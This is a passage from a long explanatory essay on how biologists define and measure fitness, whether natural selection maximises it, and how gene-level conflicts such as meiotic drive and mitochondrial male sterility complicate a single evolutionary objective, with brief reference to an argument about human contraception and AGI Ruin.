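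Now suppose that crowding kills the same share of newborns and one-year-olds every winter. A stable population of early breeders then has a winter survival rate of 1/2. A late breeder must survive two winters, so in this population it leaves only 3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75 successors and cannot spread. Early breeders can spread among late breeders, so they win, as they did in the empty habitat.

Lifetime output therefore predicts the winner if crowding kills newborns, and the growth rate predicts it if crowding kills all ages equally. A biologist who chooses between the two measures without knowing how crowding works is guessing, which Diekmann calls "ostrich policy".

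In another version of the model, neither measure works. Newborns compete with newborns, and one-year-olds that have put off breeding compete with one another. Waiting is the better strategy when few others wait, because most that wait survive to have 3 offspring. As waiting becomes more common, their survival falls. When survival drops to 2/3, waiting yields 3 × 2/3 = 2 offspring, the same as breeding at once. If crowding among the waiters is strong enough to lower survival that far, the population settles at a mixture of early and late breeding in which neither strategy is better. Diekmann concludes that in cases like this, with more than one kind of crowding, "the whole idea of a fitness measure is simply nonsense".

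### Children, grandchildren and distant descendants

The two breeders also show that measuring a time horizon in generations or in years can change who is ahead. Late breeders are ahead in every generation, with 3 children and 9 grandchildren to the early breeders' 2 and 4, but in the empty habitat they are behind on every date.

A count of children can also disagree with a count of grandchildren. Diekmann retells R. A. Fisher's explanation of why males and females are usually about equally common. Every child has one mother and one father, so if females outnumber males, the average male has more children than the average female. A mother who then produces extra sons will have more grandchildren.

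Suppose that every mother has 3 daughters and 1 son, ignoring deaths. With three females to each male, a daughter has 4 children and a son fathers 12. An ordinary mother has 3 × 4 + 12 = 24 grandchildren. A mother with only 3 children, all of them sons, has 36. She does worse than the others if we count children and better if we count grandchildren.

If both daughters and sons inherit a mother's tendency to have sons, males become more common over later generations and the advantage of having sons shrinks. Once the sexes are equally common, a mother with 3 sons has 12 grandchildren and a mother with 4 children of either sex has 16. Whether the tendency does well over many generations depends on how quickly the population changes, which can't be determined by counting one mother's grandchildren. Researchers can use records of human families to test how often counts at different generations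 disagree in practice.

### Fitness as a propensity

Philosophers have tried to find a single definition behind these measures, originally to answer a charge of circularity. If "the fittest" means whichever organisms leave the most offspring, saying that the fittest leave the most offspring explains nothing. That definition also gives the wrong answer when luck intervenes, as when a dark moth dies in a storm.

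In the late 1970s, Robert Brandon, Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed that fitness is a propensity, meaning a probabilistic disposition to survive and reproduce. A fit organism may still die young, just as a fragile vase may survive a fall. On this view, offspring counts are evidence of fitness rather than fitness itself, so using fitness to explain reproductive success is no longer circular.

The difficulty is turning a propensity into a number. In *Taming fitness*, Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat (2020) compare a fair die with a loaded one that lands only on one or six. Both average 3.5, but the loaded die's rolls vary much more. Similarly, two organisms with the same expected number of offspring can have different prospects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* gives an example of Brandon's in which one organism has 2 offspring every year and another has 1 and 3 in alternate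 years. Both average 2, but over ten generations the first line grows 1,024-fold and the second 243-fold.

Brandon allowed for this by subtracting a correction from expected offspring:

fitness = Σ P(Q) Q − f(E, σ²).

Here Q is a possible number of offspring, P(Q) is its probability, E is the environment and σ² is the variance. Brandon called f a dummy function because biologists can specify it only after examining the particular case. According to an objection in the encyclopedia entry, f must cover not only variance but also lopsided distributions and competitors' strategies, so the list of corrections may have no end. On this view, the formula describes a family of measurements rather than defining one quantity.

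Elliott Sober, in *The two faces of fitness*, contrasts this mathematical concept with an older one, in which fitness meant an organism's vigour or how well it suited its surroundings. He illustrates the difference with a result from the geneticist John Gillespie. If offspring numbers vary independently among individuals, a type's fitness in a population of N is roughly its expected number of offspring minus σ²/N, where σ² is the variance in offspring number. A type that leaves 0 or 2 offspring with equal probability therefore has a disadvantage of about 0.1 against a type that always leaves 1 in a population of ten, but almost none in a population of a million. Sober infers that fitness in the mathematical sense is not a property of an organism alone, since it changes with population size. Philosophers still dispute the mathematics, and *Much Ado About 'N'othing*, forthcoming in *The Journal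 of Philosophy*, defends the propensity view and argues that the case against it has rested on errors for decades.

Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey tried to remove the open-ended correction in 2013 by extending the time horizon without limit. Their definition is

F = exp( lim (1/t) E[ln n(t)] ) as t → ∞,

where n(t) is the number of descendants at time t and E is the average over all the lines of descent the organism might have. For the two annual plants it gives 2 and 1.87, so it favours the steady type. It also favours an organism certain to leave 1 offspring over one that leaves 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both can expect 1 descendant in every later generation, but the second organism's line has about an 86 per cent chance of dying out within ten generations and is almost certain to die out eventually.

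The definition works only under certain conditions, such as population sizes that do not fluctuate chaotically. Doulcier and colleagues object more fundamentally that averaging over the long run makes sense if good and bad conditions keep returning, but many environmental changes are irreversible. A longer period may restore some regularity, but it also gives descendants time to mutate and alter their surroundings, until their success has little to do with the differences between the original organisms. They conclude that no general value of fitness can both explain and predict evolution.

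### Does the ecology settle the matter?

André Ariew and Richard Lewontin had reached a similar conclusion in *The Confusions of Fitness* (2004). They argue that biologists use "fitness" for two incommensurable things. Darwin's fitness is the match between an organism's traits and its environment, and it is supposed to explain why some organisms leave more offspring. In population genetics, fitness is a number that biologists put into an equation to predict whether a type will become more common. The right equation depends on the organism's life history, such as whether generations overlap. Even a biologist who knows everything about an organism's traits and environment still has to work out which number to use for that kind of life history. Ariew and Lewontin therefore deny that one definition of fitness works for all evolutionary dynamics.

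*When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) suggests a reply. It begins from "one master fitness concept", the long-run growth rate of a type in a specified environment. This is written ρ(X, E), where X is the type and E is its environment, including the other members of its species. Invasion fitness is the value of ρ for a rare mutant in the environment its established rivals create. If that environment is constant, a type's growth rate is positive exactly when its lifetime output is above 1, so growth rate and lifetime output always give the same prediction about whether it will spread.

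The early and late breeders show this. When early breeders are established and crowding kills half of all newborns, a late breeder's lifetime output is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, and its yearly growth factor is √1.5, or about 1.22. Both measures are 1 for the early breeders. Lifetime output and growth rate disagreed earlier only because the growth rates were for an empty habitat. Other apparent rivals are the same quantity in different units. *Context Matters*, part of a recent exchange about the geometric mean, shows that this mean and the growth rate coincide where chance plays no role.

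This is a good but limited answer to Ariew and Lewontin. Biologists who know the ecology can say which measure predicts the outcome, so they do not choose it by taste. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* (2012) makes the compatible point that the measure a researcher uses depends on the question and the available data, but the process under study can still be objective.

Metz and colleagues acknowledge limits to the master concept, which assumes that the mutant is rare in a large population and has no effect on its environment at first. If animals interact with only a few neighbours, biologists can sometimes use inclusive fitness, but "in ultimate generality the concept of fitness resists further extension". The master concept also leaves out the chance events that eliminate most new mutations, which is why Smith and colleagues prefer to compare mutations' probabilities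 of taking over the population.

Something can depend on the environment and still be an objective. A company that maximises profit has the same objective whether it makes umbrellas in one market or sunglasses in another. Invasion fitness resembles profit in this respect, since it can rank any two rare types once the environment is fixed. But in evolution the winning type changes the environment, which may change the ranking. Diekmann illustrates this with traffic. Driving on the left is unbeatable in Britain and driving on the right is unbeatable in France, yet neither rule is better. Invasion fitness only measures which newcomers can spread in each country.

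The second condition for a single objective was that rival measures agree on which of two designs does better. In many cases they do, given a particular established population, form of crowding and time horizon. Without those details, the question of which design does better often has no answer. Smith and colleagues accept this and recommend studying many design principles, such as fast growth or dormancy, instead of one universal principle called fitness. They also argue that long-term success belongs to genetic lineages, whereas the contraception argument is about whole people.

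The choice of measure hardly matters for people who use contraception to stay childless, but it does matter for the many who use it only to postpone births. If a woman has two children at 35 instead of 25, and their prospects are the same, her lifetime reproductive output does not change. But the delay makes her children's share of the population about 18 per cent smaller if the population is growing by 2 per cent a year, and about 11 per cent larger if it is shrinking by 1 per cent a year. Whether postponing births raises her fitness, lowers it or leaves it unchanged therefore depends on the measure used and on how the population is changing.

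## Whether natural selection maximises fitness

Invasion fitness predicts which newcomers can spread, once a biologist has specified the established population and the form of crowding. For fitness to be a single objective, selection would also have to raise it as one successful newcomer replaced another, or at least settle where it is highest. Biologists disagree about whether this happens. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch quotes ecology textbooks that assume selection maximises fitness, and contrasts them with population geneticists, most of whom doubt that the assumption can be justified.

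Part of the trouble is that "maximise" has several meanings. The quantity in question may be the mean fitness of a population or the fitness of each organism in it. The claim may concern equilibrium, the state in which gene frequencies have stopped changing, or the direction of change before then. Birch combines these distinctions into four claims. (A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, including its behaviour.)

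| Claim | Concerns | Content |
|---|---|---|
| MAX-A | Mean fitness at equilibrium | A population is at a stable equilibrium of its gene frequencies "if and only if its mean fitness is maximized" |
| MAX-B | Mean fitness during change | If a population is away from equilibrium, selection will "reliably drive it in the direction of greater mean fitness", though something else may stop it short of a maximum |
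| MAX-C | Individual fitness at equilibrium | A population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when all its members have "the phenotype that maximizes their individual fitness within the set of feasible options" |
| MAX-D | Individual fitness during change | If a population is away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves it "in the direction of a point at which all organisms adopt" that phenotype, even if it never arrives |

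MAX-A and MAX-B come from a picture the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. In it, each point on a landscape represents a possible mixture of alleles in the population, and the point's height represents the population's mean fitness. Selection moves the population uphill until it reaches a peak. MAX-C and MAX-D draw more on economics, where theorists model people as choosing the best option open to them. Birch argues in a companion chapter, *Fitness maximization*, that none of the four claims implies any other, so each needs its own evidence.

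### When success depends on what others do

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in economics and biology, shows how selection can lower mean fitness. Suppose that animals meet in random pairs and that each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. Offspring behave as their parent did. If p is the share of defectors, the average numbers of offspring are

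cooperators: 3(1 − p) + 0p = 3 − 3p

defectors: 5(1 − p) + 1p = 5 − 4p.

Defectors are ahead by 2 − p, which is positive whatever the value of p, so their share grows until they have replaced the cooperators. The mean for the whole population is

(1 − p)(3 − 3p) + p(5 − 4p) = 3 − p − p².

The population's mean fitness falls by two thirds, from 3 when nobody defects to 1 when everybody does, and selection alone causes this fall.

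This is an example of frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. Similarly, in a stand of bushes competing for light, a taller plant shades its neighbours and can gain more energy from the extra light than it uses to grow a trunk. Taller plants then spread until the stand consists of trees. The stand receives no more sunlight than before, but every plant now has to grow a trunk.

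Selection can also lower mean fitness and then settle at a stable equilibrium. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, uses the hawk-dove game, in which hawks fight over a resource, while doves share it with each other and retreat from hawks. Here every animal has a baseline of 5 offspring, the resource adds 2.5, and losing a fight subtracts 5. In a population of doves, each animal has 6.25 offspring on average. A lone hawk among them has 7.5, so hawks spread until they make up half the population, when hawks and doves both average 5.625. This equilibrium is stable, but mean fitness is lower than in the all-dove population, which contradicts both MAX-A and MAX-B.

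In some models, selection even brings a population to a point where its fitness is at a minimum. For example, the birds in a population may all have beaks suited to the same medium-sized seeds, and competition for those seeds may be so intense that any bird with a slightly larger or smaller beak does better than the rest. Birch explains that theorists call this an evolutionary branching point because the population may then split into two types that evolve in different directions.

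### Two genes at once

Mean fitness can fall even if the fitness of every genotype (combination of alleles) is fixed. Birch notes that mean fitness rises reliably in the simplest textbook models, which involve one gene, random mating, fixed fitnesses and differences in survival only. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran showed that this result doesn't extend to two genes. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, summarises Moran's proof that mean fitness may decrease from one generation to the next, that equilibria do not generally occur where mean fitness levels off, and that allele frequencies alone do not determine mean fitness.

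A simplified case with one copy of each gene per organism shows how this can happen. Suppose alleles A and B work well together, as do a and b, but the mixed pairs Ab and aB halve an organism's fitness. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1. If it mates at random and the two genes are on different chromosomes, half the matings are between AB and ab, and half the offspring of those matings have a mixed pair. Mixed pairs therefore make up a quarter of the next generation, and mean fitness falls to 0.875.

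Selection then reduces the mixed pairs from 25 per cent of the population to 14 per cent of the parents of the next generation. But when those parents mate, they create more mixed pairs than selection removed. Mixed pairs make up 32 per cent of the following generation, and mean fitness falls again, to about 0.84. All four alleles stay at a frequency of one half throughout. The population therefore stays at the same point on Wright's landscape while its mean fitness changes, so a landscape drawn over allele frequencies can't represent this case.

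According to Birch, selection on an allele depends only on whether its current carriers do better than non-carriers, not on how it will perform in the combinations of alleles that later generations inherit.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930, seems to rule these examples out. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics, as Price (1972) recounts in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*. The theorem equates the rate of increase in a population's fitness with its additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the part of the variation in fitness that can be predicted by giving each allele a separate effect and adding the effects up. Because a variance can't be negative, early readers took the theorem to mean that mean fitness never falls, which would establish MAX-B.

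Fisher can't have meant this, since in 1941 he constructed an example in which mean fitness declines. Price's new reading removed the contradiction. He argued that the theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that would occur if alleles became more or less common while their effects on fitness stayed the same.

The prisoner's dilemma shows that mean fitness can fall even though Fisher's theorem is correct. When 10 per cent of the population defects, defectors average 4.6 offspring, cooperators average 2.7 and the population averages 2.89. In the next generation the share of defectors rises to 0.1 × 4.6/2.89, or about 16 per cent. If both types still had 4.6 and 2.7 offspring, this shift would raise the mean by 0.11, to 3.00. Fisher's theorem gives the same increase, calculated as the variance in fitness divided by the mean (0.325/2.89). But both types now meet more defectors,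 so defectors average only 4.36 offspring and cooperators 2.52. The actual mean therefore falls by 0.07, to 2.82.

The general version for sexual organisms has the same structure. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of allele i and βᵢ its average effect, meaning the contribution to fitness that the best-fitting sum of separate allele effects assigns to it. Each organism has two copies of the gene, so mean fitness is 2ΣPᵢβᵢ. With a prime for the next generation's values, the total change is

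ΔW̄ = 2Σ(P′ᵢβ′ᵢ − Pᵢβᵢ),

while the change in Fisher's theorem keeps the old effects:

Δ_F W̄ = 2Σ(P′ᵢ − Pᵢ)βᵢ = σ²_A / W̄,

where σ²_A is the additive genetic variance. Nobody in this debate now disputes the algebra. The dispute is about whether the partial change is the part that natural selection causes.

Grafen argues that Fisher's partial change in mean fitness is the right measure of selection's effect. In one example, three genotypes with fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 make up 20, 40 and 40 per cent of a population. Mean fitness rises by 0.007 in a generation if the organisms mate at random, and by 0.022 if they fertilise themselves. Selection must have had the same effect in both cases, because the same parents had the same numbers of offspring. Fisher's partial change is 0.011 in both. The difference between this and the total change comes from how mating sorts alleles into genotypes,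 which would also alter the population's average height even if height made no difference to fitness. Grafen also excludes later changes in the genotypes' fitness. He argues that Darwin's central point was that selection works without foresight, so a measure of selection should depend only on conditions at the time it acts.

This is persuasive about mating systems. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, selection causes defectors to spread, and their spread lowers everyone's number of offspring. Birch therefore denies that the partial change is the effect of selection, and compares selection to someone who pushes a population uphill with one hand while reshaping the hill with the other. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that the "environment" would then have to include the population's genetic make-up, which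 selection changes whenever it acts. The suggestion then amounts to saying that mean fitness rises when this feedback is absent.

Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, acknowledges that Price's objection to the partial change has been widely adopted. Even on Grafen's view, selection can contribute positively to mean fitness in every generation while mean fitness keeps falling. The partial change may be the right measure of the strength of selection, but it does not show that selection raises mean fitness over time.

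### When selection does optimise something

Selection can still optimise a fixed quantity under some conditions. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, worked out exactly what those conditions are. As in their earlier work, ρ(X, E) is the growth rate of type X in environment E. Setting aside lasting genetic constraints, they proved that evolution optimises a fixed quantity if and only if there are functions ψ and φ such that

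sign ρ(X, E) = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)].

This means each type has a single score, ψ, and each environment has a single number, φ, for how favourable it is. A type's population grows if ψ + φ is above zero and shrinks if it is below zero.

The score ψ then works as an objective, because every successful mutant has a higher score than the type it replaces. The population of an established type X_r is stable in the environment E that it creates, so ψ(X_r) + φ(E) = 0. A mutant X can spread in that environment only if ψ(X) + φ(E) > 0, which means ψ(X) > ψ(X_r).

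For the early and late breeders, ψ depends on which ages crowding kills. If it kills only newborns, ψ is the logarithm of lifetime output before crowding, which is higher for late breeders. If it kills all ages equally, ψ is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in an empty habitat, which is higher for early breeders. Selection therefore has a definite objective in each case, but the two objectives differ.

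A rising score doesn't imply that the population is better off. Since ψ(X_r) + φ(E) is always zero for an established type, a higher score goes with a less favourable environment. Half of all newborns survive in a stable population of early breeders, but only a third survive once late breeders have taken over. The average animal leaves one surviving successor in both populations. Metz and colleagues mention that biologists often describe lifetime reproductive success as both maximised and equal to 1. Both descriptions can be true because the winning type would do better than its rivals in the same environment, but only replaces itself in the environment it creates.

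The prisoner's dilemma also passes their test, because selection optimises any score that ranks defectors above cooperators, even though mean fitness falls.

Some bacteria fail the test. One strain of *E. coli* makes a toxin, a second is sensitive to it, and a third is resistant. The toxin-makers kill the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain grows faster than the resistant one, which bears the cost of resistance. The resistant strain in turn grows faster than the toxin-makers, because it does not have to produce the toxin. A single score would need to satisfy

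ψ(toxin-making) > ψ(sensitive) > ψ(resistant) > ψ(toxin-making),

which no set of numbers can do. Each strain can replace another, but selection isn't bringing the population closer to anything. Birch uses rock-paper-scissors cycles like this one as evidence against assuming MAX-D, since every step is a success for the type that spreads and yet the steps do not accumulate.

Metz and colleagues conclude that optimisation works only when the feedback between organisms and their environment is "of a particularly simple kind", but they had not managed to describe which kinds of biology produce such feedback. Human reproduction depends on food, disease, mates, allies and rivals, and each of these can favour a different sort of person, so a single number is unlikely to summarise them all.

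### Organisms as maximisers

Behavioural ecologists can accept all this, because they usually ask what an individual animal would do if it were trying to maximise its fitness, given how others behave. A population of defectors fits this approach well. A lone cooperator among them would have no offspring instead of 1, so each defector is doing the best it can. The population is at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can gain by switching alone. Birch describes the organisms in such a state as maximising conditionally, since each makes the best response to the others even if mean fitness is as low as it can be.

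MAX-C is therefore consistent with the examples that refute MAX-A, but it is a weaker claim. Just as drivers do best to keep left in some countries and right in others, the members of two populations can all be making their best responses without selection having favoured one population's behaviour over the other's.

Genetics creates a separate difficulty for MAX-C. The best-known example is the allele that causes sickle-cell disease. People with two copies have the disease, while people with one copy are healthier than those with none where malaria is common. Suppose that the fitnesses of people with no copies, one copy and two copies are 0.9, 1 and 0.2, and let q be the frequency of the sickle-cell allele. Under random mating, the average fitness of people who carry each allele, counted once per copy, is

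ordinary allele: 0.9(1 − q) + 1q = 0.9 + 0.1q

sickle-cell allele: 1(1 − q) + 0.2q = 1 − 0.8q.

Selection stops changing the allele frequencies when the two alleles have equal average fitness, at q = 1/9. About 79 per cent of people then have no copies of the sickle-cell allele, 20 per cent have one and 1 per cent have two. The population's mean fitness is 0.911, the highest possible for any q under random mating, so MAX-A is true here. But MAX-C is false, because only the roughly 20 per cent of people with one copy have the fittest genotype.

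The difference is even clearer if everyone in the population starts with one copy of the sickle-cell allele. Everyone then has the best genotype, and mean fitness is 1. A quarter of their children inherit no copies and a quarter inherit two, which reduces mean fitness to 0.775. Selection then makes the sickle-cell allele rarer. Mean fitness rises to 0.911, as MAX-B predicts, but the share of people with the best genotype falls from 50 to 20 per cent, contrary to MAX-D.

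Peter Hammerstein's streetcar theory (1996) is an attempt to rescue MAX-C by taking a longer view. Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. Genetic details determine the temporary stops, such as the sickle-cell equilibrium. If a mutation produced an allele that protected against malaria without causing disease, it would spread and the population would move on. A population can stay at the final stop only if no feasible mutant can do better, and Hammerstein argues that this stop will be a Nash equilibrium.

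A population reaches the final stop only if the right mutations occur and the environment favours the same traits until they do. Theory alone can't establish whether these conditions hold. Birch cites the geneticists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who expect populations in newly colonised surroundings to be near a temporary stop. Such a stop can last thousands of years, as it has with the sickle-cell allele. Streetcar theory therefore supports a long-run version of MAX-C, but doesn't guarantee that any particular population has reached the final stop.

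### Formal Darwinism

Grafen has tried to connect selection with good design without relying on mutation. His Formal Darwinism project combines Price's equation for changes in gene frequency with the mathematics economists use for rational choice, in which an agent picks the option with the highest value of some quantity.

A population has "scope for selection" if the average of some heritable number, real or hypothetical, is expected to change in the next generation. It has "potential for positive selection" if selection would favour some feasible phenotype, even one that no organism has yet. Grafen proved that a population has neither if and only if every organism has the best feasible phenotype. If all organisms fall equally short of the best, there is potential for positive selection but no scope for selection. If they differ in fitness, there is scope, and the frequency of each allele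 changes by its covariance with relative fitness.

Grafen's 2002 proofs left out social behaviour. In 2006 he extended them to include it, with inclusive fitness as the quantity that organisms maximise, provided that effects are additive. Frequency dependence has remained largely unsolved. One proposal treats the present mixture of phenotypes as part of each organism's environment, but the best phenotype may then change every generation.

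In 2014 Grafen described his results as supporting "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization". Birch thinks this goes too far, because a population with neither scope nor potential for selection need not be at a stable equilibrium. If everyone has one copy of the sickle-cell allele, there is no scope for selection because everyone is equally fit, and no potential because everyone already has the best phenotype. Yet the population changes as soon as it reproduces. When the allele is at its stable frequency of 1/9, there is scope because people still differ in fitness, and potential because selection would favour resistance to malaria without sickle-cell disease.

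Grafen himself had pointed out such cases and granted that they "call into question the meaning and value of the links". In the companion chapter, Birch offers a more sympathetic reading, on which Grafen has defined a special kind of equilibrium and proved that MAX-C is true of it. It remains unknown, though, how often evolution reaches such an equilibrium. The theorems describe what a perfectly adapted population would be like, but do not show that selection tends to produce one.

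### What evolved organisms act as if they maximise

Even if organisms evolve to look like maximisers, we still have to work out what they appear to maximise. In *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, Paternotte (2020) contrasts two ways of doing this. Grafen started with general equations and added restrictions, while in 2016 Okasha and Johannes Martens started with specific games and asked what relatives playing them would evolve to act as if they wanted.

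When payoffs are additive, a player behaves as if it were maximising its inclusive fitness, valuing its partner's offspring at r times its own. When payoffs are not additive, this weighting can give the wrong answer. Suppose that partners in the prisoner's dilemma have a relatedness of 0.6 and that nearly everyone cooperates. A player that defects against a cooperator gains 2 offspring, and its partner loses 3. The weighted sum changes by 2 − (0.6 × 3) = 0.2, so by this weighting, defection should spread.

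But relatedness also affects who meets whom. If defectors are rare, a defector's partner is another defector with probability 0.6, so defectors average (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 5) = 2.6 offspring. Cooperators average 3, so selection eliminates the defectors.

A different quantity, which Grafen had suggested in 1979, gives the right answer in this game. It is r times the payoff a player would get if its partner made the same choice, plus (1 − r) times the payoff it gets against its partner's actual behaviour. Evolved players would act as if their own choice might also determine their partner's. Paternotte applied Okasha and Martens's method to other kinds of interaction and concluded that no single function is likely to work for all of them.

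In 2015, Laurent Lehmann, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull studied populations divided into local groups and found no simple, general goal that evolved individuals act as if they pursue. In their model, selection favours alleles that succeed over many generations, but this does not translate into a quantity that one individual could maximise by its own behaviour unless selection is weak. Under weak selection, individuals act as if they were maximising a combination of their own payoff, the payoff they would get if everyone in the group did the same, and their lead over local rivals. The components of this goal depend on how the population is structured.

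### The case for inclusive fitness as an approximation

In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (2019), the strongest modern defence of inclusive fitness, Levin and Grafen accept most of these results and agree that no fully general theorem shows that organisms maximise it. They argue that inclusive fitness is still the only workable principle for explaining why organisms look designed for social life.

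Part of their reply concerns small differences. In the game above, a mutant that always defects fails. Now consider a mutant that cooperates except on a fraction δ of occasions. When mutants are rare, its average number of offspring is

3 + 0.2δ − 0.6δ².

For δ = 1 this is 2.6, as before. But for any δ below one third it is more than 3, so a mutant that defects occasionally will spread, as the weighted sum predicted. The weighted sum fails for large differences because two related mutants then often defect on the same occasion, whereas mutants that rarely defect almost never do so together. Levin and Grafen expect inherited differences in behaviour to be small in populations near equilibrium, and they think most of the animals that biologists study live in such populations. Small differences are the weak-selection condition that Birch used to defend Hamilton's definition.

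They also argue that critics have offered no adequate replacement for inclusive fitness. Counting offspring predicts changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models, but an animal can't be designed to maximise a count that depends partly on its partners' genes.

Counting offspring is also less useful in the field. Suppose that birds occasionally have a chance to help a relative. Helpers raise fewer chicks of their own than non-helpers, so a biologist who compares the two groups will conclude that selection opposes helping. This is wrong because some recipients also carry the helping allele, and their extra chicks should count in its favour. Identifying those recipients requires genetic data that field biologists rarely have. To apply inclusive fitness, they need only estimate the cost to helpers, the benefit to recipients and the relatedness between them.

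Levin and Grafen say that treating organisms as if they maximised inclusive fitness has produced a large body of successful research, and that rival approaches have produced almost none. The approach has led biologists to study species with unusual sex ratios or patterns of relatedness, where the theory makes distinctive predictions. This is good evidence that the approach is a productive way to study organisms.

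Research on behaviour is weaker evidence that organisms actually maximise inclusive fitness. Levin and Grafen say that biologists assume maximisation when they test hypotheses about behaviour, and usually can't test the assumption itself, which would require genetic data. Birch similarly regards such research as a reasonable bet that the genetic details will not matter, and values it as a source of hypotheses. He suggests that when a trait is found to be close to the best available, biologists can infer that the special conditions for maximisation probably held in its past.

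This defence supports a modest version of premise 1 of the contraception argument, that many human traits may look as if selection had designed them to raise inclusive fitness in the conditions in which they evolved. Levin and Grafen's justification for the approximation does not extend to behaviour in conditions that are only a few generations old, such as access to the pill, because there is no reason to think that a population in such conditions is near equilibrium. The defence also does not support the claim in *AGI Ruin* that selection applied one exact and simple function throughout human evolution, since the approximation works only for small differences near equilibrium.

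Even the modest version also assumes that selection usually favours the same traits at different places in the genome. Levin and Grafen attribute part of the success of organism-level explanations to this agreement. Where an allele could gain at the expense of the others, the others tend to suppress it, and Levin and Grafen borrow the phrase "parliament of the genes" to describe them. Saying that a trait is good for the organism is then shorthand for saying that it is good for most of the organism's genes.

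## Genes and relatives with opposed interests

The fourth condition for a single objective is that it has one beneficiary, so that what counts as success for an organism also counts as success for its genes. This is often true because an ordinary allele has an even chance of reaching each child, so one more surviving child benefits all such alleles equally. But some genes are passed on in other ways, and the genes in a child do not always benefit from the same things as the genes in its mother.

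### The gene-centred view

The gene-centred view of evolution, which George Williams and Richard Dawkins popularised, explains a trait by the alleles it has helped to spread. It can account for traits that do the organism no good. Ågren and Clark (2018) define selfish genetic elements as stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes in the genome, even if the organism gains nothing or is harmed.

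Biologists who take this view often write that a gene "favours" an outcome, meaning that the outcome would leave more copies of the gene. Gardner and Ubeda (2017), in *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, turn this into a calculation by applying Hamilton's inclusive fitness to a single gene. Each gene's inclusive-fitness total depends on its own relatedness to the individuals affected. Two genes in one body are in conflict if a change in a trait gives one a positive total and the other a negative one.

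The same rule applies to every gene, but it gives the organism a single goal only if the totals for its genes agree. The rule also doesn't define a gene. For Dawkins, the beneficiary is an allele, meaning all of its copies in many bodies. Gardner and Ubeda use "gene" to mean one physical piece of DNA, because only a particular copy comes from a mother or a father. When a man passes on a copy he inherited from his mother, it becomes a paternal copy in his children, and the outcomes that favour its spread can change.

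### Unequal routes to the next generation

Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives an organism's two copies of a gene equal chances of reaching each offspring. Meiotic drive violates this rule. The best-known example is the t haplotype, a block of linked genes on chromosome 17 of the house mouse. Males with one copy produce equal numbers of sperm with and without t, but the t genes make a poison that stops sperm from swimming properly and an antidote that protects only the sperm that carry t.

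Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, report that 90 to 100 per cent of these males' offspring inherit t. In the laboratory crosses in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, 89.7 per cent of 175 offspring inherited t when only the father carried it, compared with 51.8 per cent of 203 when only the mother did, which is close to the half expected under fair inheritance.

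If a male has 10 offspring, an ordinary allele reaches 5 of them on average and t reaches about 9. Even if t reduced his offspring from 10 to 6, it would still reach about 5.4 on average. An allele can therefore pass on more copies than an ordinary one while reducing its carrier's offspring by 40 per cent.

In fact the main cost of t appears in mice that inherit two copies, which die as embryos or are sterile, depending on the variant. Suppose that they all die, that t has no other cost, and that a fraction m of a carrier male's sperm transmit it. The share of adults carrying t then settles at

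1 − √(1/m − 1).

For m = 0.9 this is two thirds, and at that point a fifth of all embryos die. Presgraves and colleagues put the share of carriers in wild populations between zero and about 30 per cent, so other forces must be keeping t rarer than this simple model predicts. Those forces have not eliminated t, which biologists think has existed in house mice for 1.5 to 2 million years, according to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*.

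Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have their own genes, which most animals and plants inherit only from their mothers. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* lists such one-sex inheritance as a general source of conflict. Suppose a plant produces 10 seeds and fathers another 10 on other plants. A mitochondrial mutation stops it from making pollen, which frees enough resources for 2 more seeds. Its mitochondrial genes now reach 12 seeds instead of 10, so the mutation spreads. But an ordinary gene in the cell nucleus, which reaches half of the plant's offspring, now reaches 6 seeds instead of 10. Botanists have found mitochondrial male sterility in many flowering plants, often along with nuclear genes that restore pollen production. In animals, a mitochondrial mutation that makes males infertile but leaves females unharmed does not directly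 reduce its own transmission, since males would not have passed it on.

Genes on the X chromosome can also differ from the rest. Gardner and Ubeda use a male's X to illustrate three sources of conflict:

- **Destination.** A male passes his X to all his daughters and none of his sons. If caring for daughters costs him 0.7 units of reproduction for each unit they gain, his X-linked genes benefit (1 against 0.7), while his ordinary genes lose (0.5 against 0.7).
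- **Origin.** His X came from his mother. Its relatedness to her children by other fathers is therefore 1/2, while the figure for his ordinary genes is 1/4.
- **Situation.** Two thirds of X chromosomes are in females. Suppose that an ornament is costly to both sexes but attracts mates only for males. X-linked genes for it spread only if the benefit to males is more than three times the cost, but ordinary genes for it need only twice the cost.

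Tooby and Cosmides had such differences in mind when they denied that an individual organism has a fitness. Gardner and Ubeda reach a milder conclusion, because ordinary genes on ordinary chromosomes make up most of the genome and have relatively little opportunity for conflict with one another.

### Parents, children and the next birth

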